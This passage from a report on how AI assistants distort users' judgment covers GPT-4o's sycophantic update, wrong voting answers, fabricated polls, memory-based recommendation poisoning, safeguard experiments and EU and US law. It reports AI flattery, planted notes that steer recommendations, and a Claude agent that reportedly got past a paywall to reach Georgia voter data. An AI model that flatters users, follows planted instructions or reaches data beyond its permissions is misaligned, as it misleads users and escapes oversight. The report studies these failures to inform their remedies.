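OpenAI thinks something like this happened. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

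The update had passed OpenAI's tests before release. Results on the standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused mostly on people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that came from giving people answers they liked.

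Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said that it would test for sycophancy before releasing models and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These plans would not by themselves remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy was common across the 11 models they examined, so the problem is wider than one faulty update.

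### Wrong answers about voting

An assistant can also mislead people simply by giving wrong or outdated answers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features, on questions that voters commonly type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

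A third of Claude's answers to the voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked in Spanish, they got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other tests produced different results.

- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), published in September, found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.
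- A study that CyberScoop describes found no errors at all when it retested two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

The first two tests found similar rates of wrong or outdated answers, but ISD judged that all of its 12% could mislead voters, while the nonprofit judged that fewer than half of its 13.9% could. The third test shows that an answer can contain no false statements and still leave out information a voter needs. A single error rate for chatbots on voting would therefore mean little without the questions asked, the services tested and the definition of an error.

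Anthropic was already working on the problem before the nonprofit published its results. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on 15 October that Claude would use a database from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, for questions on topics such as polling places. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. More than 5% of American conversations on Claude's website and apps on Election Day were about elections or voting, so even a low error rate could have affected many people. Most users wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as those for judges. Voters probably also have fewer other sources for checking an answer in those contests.

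### Invented polls in chatbots' answers

Some cases are partly deliberate and partly accidental. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of the AI answers collected since July quoted the firm's figures, covering 15 of the 63 races in the study. Most of these answers cited websites that gather polls from many firms. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster.

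The AI companies accidentally passed on the pollster's deliberate deception. Human experts had believed it too, since the *New York Times* and other organisations had picked up the figures. The 869 answers were only about 0.6% of the nearly 152,000 in the collection, but many of the questions were not about polls, so the share among answers that quoted polls must have been higher.

### Who gained and who noticed

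| Case | Who stood to gain | What users could see | Who found the problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation poisoning | The companies behind the buttons | A useful-looking button, and a stored note if they looked for it | Microsoft's security researchers | Microsoft added filters, and users can delete notes |
| GPT-4o update | Nobody by design, though users who enjoy flattery may return more often | The flattery itself | Some testers had doubts, then users complained | OpenAI restored the old version |
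| Voting answers | Nobody obvious | An answer, but no sign that it was out of date | A nonprofit | Anthropic added official data |
| Invented polls | The pollster, who gained attention | Figures with a respectable-looking source | A website that gathers polls | At least one such website removed the polls |

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was visible in the replies and many people received the same update at once, so they could compare experiences and realise that the model had changed. Recommendation poisoning gives different people different notes at different times, so someone who gets a slanted recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Microsoft could detect the pattern because it could examine links sent to many people.

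The GPT-4o update was also easier to correct, because one company had caused the problem and could undo it for everyone. Recommendation poisoning involves many companies and several assistants, and a developer that blocks new instructions must also deal with any notes its assistant has already stored. Companies that want recommendations can then try new wording, whereas nobody had a similar incentive to get around OpenAI's withdrawal of its update. Outdated voting information needs continual correction because rules, deadlines and candidates keep changing.

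### From a biased answer to a completed act

When an assistant only gives answers, a bad one does no practical harm until a person acts on it, and she may doubt it, ask a friend or lose interest first. An agent that can buy things or send messages may act before she can do any of these. Suppose Marta asks for ten recommendations, a planted note slants four of them, and she follows one of those four. An agent with permission to buy on its own might follow all four. If the agent had to ask for her approval, she could object, though most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do so when they had the chance.

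An agent's actions are also harder to correct than advice. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, and the excessive flattery stopped. If an agent had encouraged someone to resign and then sent the letter, restoring the old model would not have brought the letter back. An agent with an outdated deadline might submit a postal ballot application too late and report that the job was done. The voter would have less reason to check than if she had only received advice, because she would believe she had already applied.

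One such act occurred in October 2026. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had obtained the data on its own. Georgia officials gave a milder account, according to Compton (2026), in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*. They said that Claude had used the state's data hub to reach publicly available information and had not entered the voter registration system. People could disagree about how serious the incident was, but on either account Claude obtained the data without anyone having to believe a false answer.

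### Frequency and effects on belief

Incident reports show that something can happen outside the laboratory, but seldom how often. Like the Reddit complaints about agents, they cover visible failures, such as flattery, better than hidden ones, such as planted notes. Microsoft's count also doesn't include the total number of summary buttons or the number of people who used them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026), one of the first large studies of instructions planted in web pages, was motivated by a similar lack of data. Earlier research had shown that such attacks work under controlled conditions, but it was unclear how often they occurred or what effect they had in practice.

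The voting test does have a total, but it counts only answers to the researchers' questions. Estimating how many voters received wrong answers would also require knowing how often people asked each question and which service they used. Even that would not show how many believed the answer or missed a deadline because of it, since some would have checked an official website or received a reminder from a campaign.

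Collections of incidents can introduce their own errors. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, whose AI-written summary attributes the prompts to more than 50 companies. Microsoft counted more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies. The entry also treats the harm as having happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked real attempts. A count of harms based on such entries would therefore include attempts.

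Developers could answer some of these questions with information they already hold. With users' permission, they could search stored memories for planted notes, which would show how often attempts to plant them succeed. They could then ask an assistant the same questions with and without each note and compare the recommendations. To find out whether people's beliefs change too, researchers would have to ask the users and compare their answers with those of similar people whose assistants had no such note.

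## Safeguards that have been tested on users

Much of the harm described so far happens because people accept an AI's output without checking it well enough. Warnings did not prevent this in the autocomplete experiments. Payment with immediate feedback did help, but it is rarely available outside a laboratory. Researchers have therefore tried changing the assistant itself. A good safeguard would make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting right ones, and would take little time.

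### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Hospitals use checklists and deliberate pauses to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

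Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: make their own choice, which they could then revise; wait 30 seconds; or click a button. The table gives the percentage of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
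| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Friction cut the rate at which people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on meals where the suggestion was wrong than people who had no AI. None of the three kinds of friction was reliably better than the others, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

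Overall accuracy hardly changed because friction also made people reject some good advice. By a rough calculation, they picked the right ingredient for about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% without friction. This loss cancelled out the gain on meals where the AI was wrong, which made up a quarter of the total. If the AI had been wrong on only one meal in ten and people had reacted the same way, friction would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. Friction on every answer therefore suits an unreliable AI, or decisions in which accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

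### Questions about a plan

Many agents show their users a plan before they start work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make users think about the plan at this point. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Some had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

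People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than people who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed", so this comparison does not show that either question is better than none.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result. Looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed". But this analysis also reverses which tasks were easy and which were hard, so it may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers by mistake. If so, the assumptions question helped. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

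### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure gives users fewer wrong answers to accept. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with AI almost stopped admitting when they didn't know something. An AI that declines to answer might make people more willing to admit this, but nobody seems to have tested that effect.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how missing advice affects people's response to later advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers then compared the groups on the last two decisions, when everyone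 received advice.

The roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice, and 38% of the time if it had always given advice. For everyone else, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants also reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own judgment, and that less frequent advice keeps them willing to listen.

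Accepting more advice helps only when the advice is good, and all the advice in this experiment was good. The AI also withheld advice at random, although the instructions described it as advising when its input would be beneficial. The experiment therefore cannot show whether abstention reduces the number of errors people accept.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and confident users accept the wrong answers at the same rate as they accepted correct advice in the experiment.

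| What the AI withholds | Wrong answers shown | Share accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 38% | 7.6 |
| 20 answers at random | 16 | 53% | 8.5 |
| 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 5 | 53% | 2.7 |

An AI that is good at recognising its own mistakes would protect these users even though they trust it more. An AI that withholds answers at random would harm them slightly.

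### Confidence scores, explanations and sources

A less drastic option is to give every answer but show how far to trust it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on the words the AI was least certain about.

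The highlighting made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, presumably because they thought the checking had already been done. The diagram and the single score also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores could mislead, because language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers kept such cases in the experiment to make it realistic.

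Even an accurate confidence score may confuse people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about what "confidence" meant to them. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she would not need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it does not show whether the labels would change people's decisions.

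*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, hedged answers made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. In the other, explanations helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't examine the explanation itself.

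Sources look more promising than explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. Marta gains little from a link to her provider's terms unless she opens it.

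### Feedback on how people use the assistant

An assistant can also coach its users. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised ten fraction problems and then took a test without AI. The chatbot gave hints by default and the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants read a short message describing how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned more points for correct answers when they used less help, but the points had no cash value.

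| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for people who had AI without feedback. Maier and colleagues had predicted this benefit and tested only for an effect in that direction. By that test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, but a test that also allowed for harm would double that figure. The result is promising but uncertain. People who got feedback also did no better than people who never had AI.

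The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of asking for answers. After asking for one answer, people who got no feedback asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who got feedback. The points made people use the chatbot less in general, perhaps including for hints that could have taught them something.

Fewer than 40% of the people who had AI without feedback or points ever asked for a full answer. In the similar experiment by Liu and colleagues, most chatbot users said they had mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask explicitly may have discouraged people from requesting full answers. If so, a small change in a chatbot's default behavior could reduce such requests without an extra message after every problem.

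### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues worried that friction mostly helps people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Participants had to choose an ingredient to remove and the best replacement for it. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of answers that got both right from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at the easier part, finding the ingredient to remove, with the first group rising from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. The evidence for unequal benefits therefore comes from completely correct answers, which were rare in both groups.

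Maier and colleagues found no sign that their feedback worked better for people who enjoy thinking, though these people asked for fewer answers and scored higher on the test. Responses to abstention varied with how skilled people believed they were, but their actual accuracy at the start did not predict how they responded. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that a company testing such a feature on a mixed group of users might see no average effect and miss that it helps some and hinders others.

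### Why a useful safeguard may not be adopted

Friction slows the user down immediately, but she seldom learns which mistakes it prevented, so its benefit is easy to miss. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Google, describe a wider form of this problem. They use "alignment myopia" to mean that when developers train models on people's immediate ratings, they miss any loss of skill or independence that appears only months later.

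Researchers have compared AI assistants with the systems that recommend videos and posts. Platforms first optimised these systems for clicks. When that proved too short-sighted, many turned to longer-term measures, such as whether people kept coming back. But people also come back out of habit, so these measures did not solve the problem.

The paper reviews other research without adding new data, so its argument needs testing against the experiments. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But people liked the system about as much with friction (an average of 3.62 out of 5) as without it (3.78), a difference that could be chance, though they found the version with friction more complex. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone,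 although answering both did not make them reliably more accurate.

These results suggest that users' ratings are a poor guide to which safeguards work, though they do not show that users dislike whatever is good for them. A developer who relies on ratings has little reason to keep a safeguard that slows people down, and the GPT-4o update showed that training on ratings can make a model worse. Developers do sometimes release a less convenient product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that guide students with questions, but users have to choose these modes, so someone in a hurry can leave them off.

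A preference for convenience isn't always a mistake. Marta may not want to become an expert on internet tariffs, and a company that forced her to learn about them would be wasting her time. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and note that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. One compromise would be to let users decide in advance, when they aren't in a hurry, which decisions should involve friction.

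Denton and colleagues want developers to train models on long-term effects, but concede that these are slow to measure and hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking users' approvals against an independent measure of how well they supervise, which developers could do sooner. Developers could get this measure by planting known errors and counting how many of them users catch. This would not detect a skill that fades over years, but it would show more reliably than ratings whether a safeguard works.

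### From advice to agents

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend friction for agents, though they did not test it. Users might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or verify an action before the agent takes it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, which are much simpler to judge than an agent's work.

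Repetition is another difficulty. A 30-second wait before each of 50 permission requests would add 25 minutes to a job. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. The main experiments in this section each took place in a single session, so they cannot show whether people would also learn to click through the added friction.

| Measure | Best evidence | Untested with agents |
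|---|---|---|
| Deciding or waiting before seeing advice | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%, with no overall gain in accuracy | Whether it still works after dozens of requests |
| Questions about a plan | Ghosh and colleagues: one question worked better than another, but not clearly better than none | Whether people catch errors while the agent carries out the plan |
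| Withholding advice | Wolczynski and colleagues: confident people accepted more of the later advice, all of it correct | Whether people cope when an agent stops and hands a task back |
| Showing uncertainty | Villavicencio and colleagues: displays changed agreement and checking, but not accuracy | Whether scores draw attention to the riskiest actions |
| Feedback on one's own use | Maier and colleagues: people solved about 66% of test problems instead of 60% | Whether feedback on past approvals helps people catch errors |

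## Law and public administration

A developer with little commercial reason to slow its users down may still do so if the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has three provisions relevant to how people think when they use AI. Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation, Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 4 concerns what an organisation's staff know about AI. These duties apply to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to deployers, which use the systems in their work.

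### The rules now in force

The EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus. It published the law on 24 July 2026, and the law took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Provision | Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | No harmful manipulation, and no harmful exploitation of vulnerable people | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement rules since 2 August 2026 |
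| Article 4 | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the wording of the two manipulation bans. It added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

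Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, public services and policing. The omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for these uses and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for applying the Act. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so until then a benefits office could use an old system that does not meet Article 14.

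### When influence becomes illegal manipulation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet to breach Article 5(1)(a). The table applies them to the biased autocomplete from the experiments described earlier, as if a company had offered it to the public in the EU. The last column applies them to an invented case, in which a writing assistant misleads Marta about the risk of a worthless investment and steers her letters to her bank towards moving her savings into it.

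| Condition | Political autocomplete | Savings autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable | Yes |
| The techniques aim to distort behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Doubtful | Yes, if she moves money she would have kept |
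| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely | Yes |

Whether the political autocomplete meets the second condition is arguable. Its suggestions are in plain view, while most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice. But the Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The researchers deliberately made the assistant favour one side, which looks like purposeful manipulation. A model that picked up the same slant from its training data could also be covered, because the guidelines include systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. However, they exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

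A warning label might not protect the company. The European Commission notes that the ban covers influence that people know about but cannot resist, and warnings did not reduce the autocomplete's effect.

The third condition requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. The guidelines extend this to forming opinions and beliefs, and an effect only has to be likely. Still, the experiments measured survey answers, and nobody knows whether the participants later voted or donated differently.

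Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and the factors they list are its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Someone who has become half a point more favourable to standardized testing has suffered none of these harms. A slant that reached millions of voters would be more serious, but the guidelines mention societal harm mainly as something that can add to individual harm. An assistant could therefore shift many people's political opinions without breaking this rule.

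A regulator might read the guidelines differently. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding in *Prohibited practices* and says that each case needs its own assessment. Regulators also have reason to read the ban narrowly, as the Commission advises, because fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

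Consumer law closes part of this gap. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice can be illegal if it is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, even without proof of significant harm. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books would probably fall outside the AI Act, since buyers lost at most a few dollars, but it could well break consumer law. Consumer law would not cover a political autocomplete, because it sells nothing.

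A lower threshold for political influence would also be dangerous. Newspapers and campaigners regularly shift opinions, and a regulator that could punish any AI system for doing the same would have to decide which political arguments are acceptable. The guidelines try to avoid this by exempting lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge it. The persuasive political chatbots in the earlier experiments were open about arguing a case, but many of their claims were inaccurate, so they would only partly fit this description.

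### Accidental harm and vulnerable users

The ban also covers harm that nobody intended. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise dangerously. Its provider meant to help them but could have foreseen the risk. The guidelines also note that training on human feedback can teach a model to manipulate people. GPT-4o's flattery after one update came partly from training on users' ratings. A similar update could therefore break the law if it was likely to cause significant harm and the developer had not taken adequate precautions.

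A chatbot that invents facts by accident gets more lenient treatment if its provider has told users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A general chatbot that gives someone the wrong polling date is a difficult case, because its developer did not design it for elections but knows people ask it about them.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Like the general ban in Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, since these groups may already find it harder to protect themselves. The Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Debt or temporary unemployment can count as an economic situation,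 but loneliness cannot, because anyone might experience it. Many of the users whom Sharma and colleagues graded as severely vulnerable, such as people in an acute crisis, may therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that both bans set a high threshold and that some of their elements are highly subjective. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission considered whether to extend them. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 people and organisations that responded to its consultation proposed further bans. Several raised addictive design, and AI companions were a recurring concern. The Commission judged that the existing bans already cover the most harmful addictive designs and may cover some companions, and it promised to monitor both.

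The Commission's evidence was limited. Most member states saw no need for changes but said they had little experience of the bans so far. The Commission also drew on 3,791 incidents in the OECD's database, which relies mostly on media reports. Article 5 is largely about influence that users never notice, and such a database will contain few cases of it.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

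California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, regulates a type of product rather than a type of harm. The governor signed it in October 2025. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that a business uses only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators also need a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

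It is much easier to check whether a reminder appeared than whether a chatbot appreciably impaired someone's ability to decide. People injured by a violation can also sue the operator themselves. But the law would not cover Marta's writing assistant, and the required reminders may do little for users who already know they are talking to a machine. In the sycophancy experiments, participants who talked to an AI about their own conflicts still became surer that they were right.

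### Oversight and knowledge of AI

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

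Awareness is the weakest of these requirements, because people can know about a bias and still show it. When Jones and colleagues warned students that an AI adviser might be wrong, many kept following it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly rather than only require awareness of it. They point out that the bias also depends on the system's design and on the conditions of use, which are largely up to the deployer. An official with 200 cases to finish by the evening will defer to the software more than one with 20, regardless of any warning about bias in the manual.

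A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. It can check that a manual mentions automation bias more easily than it can check that an official kept it in mind in practice. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues more generally that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough.

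For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each would miss 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If both trust the same high confidence score from the software, they may miss the same cases, and the share missed by both could stay close to 60%.

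Article 14 would not apply to Marta's agent even after 2027, because comparing internet tariffs for a private customer is not one of the high-risk uses.

Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council argue that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

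The change may do less harm than it seems to, because people can know about AI without being able to catch its mistakes. In the study of silent defects, programmers who were better at Python fixed more of the defects, while experience of delegating to agents made no detectable difference. A caseworker who knows the rules on housing benefit may likewise catch more of the software's mistakes than a colleague who has taken a course on how language models work. Article 4 partly allows for this by directing organisations to consider their staff's existing knowledge and the setting in which they will use the AI.

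### Officials who use AI

Governments also set rules for their own staff. In the United States, under an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, a federal use of AI is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, train the people who operate them, make sure that humans can intervene, and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

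The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and to have people validate any high-risk decision influenced by AI. Under both sets of rules, officials can use AI fairly freely for first drafts and summaries, but the public body remains responsible for the decision. Neither makes clear how much an official must read for her approval to count as her own decision. If an AI summary of a 60-page file omits the applicant's disability, an official who reads only the summary has technically made the decision, but without knowing the most important fact.

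In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. These were their own estimates, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of the same product, with 1,000 licences, and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Neither trial measured whether officials became better or worse at working without the assistant, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could still supervise it after several years of use.

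### Degrees of authority

Rules like these often depend on whether there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues that such categories are too crude because the division of work between people and AI shifts gradually. The framework describes this division along three continuous dimensions: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. Each dimension has thresholds at which an organisation needs a different kind of control.

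Suppose a city introduces AI to process building permits. In the first year, the AI checks whether applications are complete. In the second, it recommends decisions, and an official reads each file before signing. In the third, the official signs 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. There is a human in the loop in all three years, but on Engin's scales the AI has gained autonomy and, in practice, much of the authority, while the official remains accountable for decisions she no longer has time to examine. The city crossed a threshold somewhere between the second and third years, and it might now need independent audits of a sample of cases or a limit on how many recommendations one person may sign.

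Engin wants governance to do more than prevent harm. Under the paper's trust-utility approach, the right amount of oversight lets an organisation benefit from AI while people have good reason to trust the result. A city would gain nothing from the software if officials had to re-examine every complete application from scratch. Letting them sign 200 a day might save a lot of money, but Engin would not count that as a success if nobody could properly answer for the decisions any more.

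The framework also addresses a weakness in one-off approvals. Developers keep updating AI systems, so one that was safe when the city approved it may behave differently a year later. Under fixed categories, a system needs another review only if it changes category, whereas Engin's scales are meant to show gradual change.

Engin acknowledges that no study has followed organisations over time to see whether the framework works, and that authority, autonomy and accountability have no validated measures yet. Without such measures, two inspectors could disagree about whether the permit office has crossed a threshold, and a law needs limits that people can recognise. Article 14 already contains a simpler version of this idea. It requires oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

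### Keeping offices and telephones

Oversight by officials does not help citizens who cannot reach an official. *From Principles to Practice* (Bray, 2026), an essay for the National Academy of Public Administration in the United States, proposes a "right to analog" that would let people complete any dealings with the government without the internet or AI. They could use staffed offices and telephone lines that reach a person within a reasonable time. AI might flag applications that need attention, but trained staff would decide them and explain the decision. Bray also wants governments to measure whether people feel in control and can appeal effectively, and to give these measures as much weight as efficiency.

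Bray's main reason is freedom of choice, and the essay contains no data on costs or results. The research on lost skills suggests another reason. An office that handles some cases without AI keeps people who can still do the job. They could take over during an outage or judge whether the software has started making strange decisions. Handling these cases would also give officials the regular unaided practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

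A right to analog would require a city to pay for two systems, and the slower one may serve fewer and fewer people. The right could also fail to keep AI out of the decision, since the clerk at the counter might type the application into the same software and read out its answer. To prevent that, the right would need to cover how officials reach the decision as well as how people apply.

### Duties that people may be unable to fulfil

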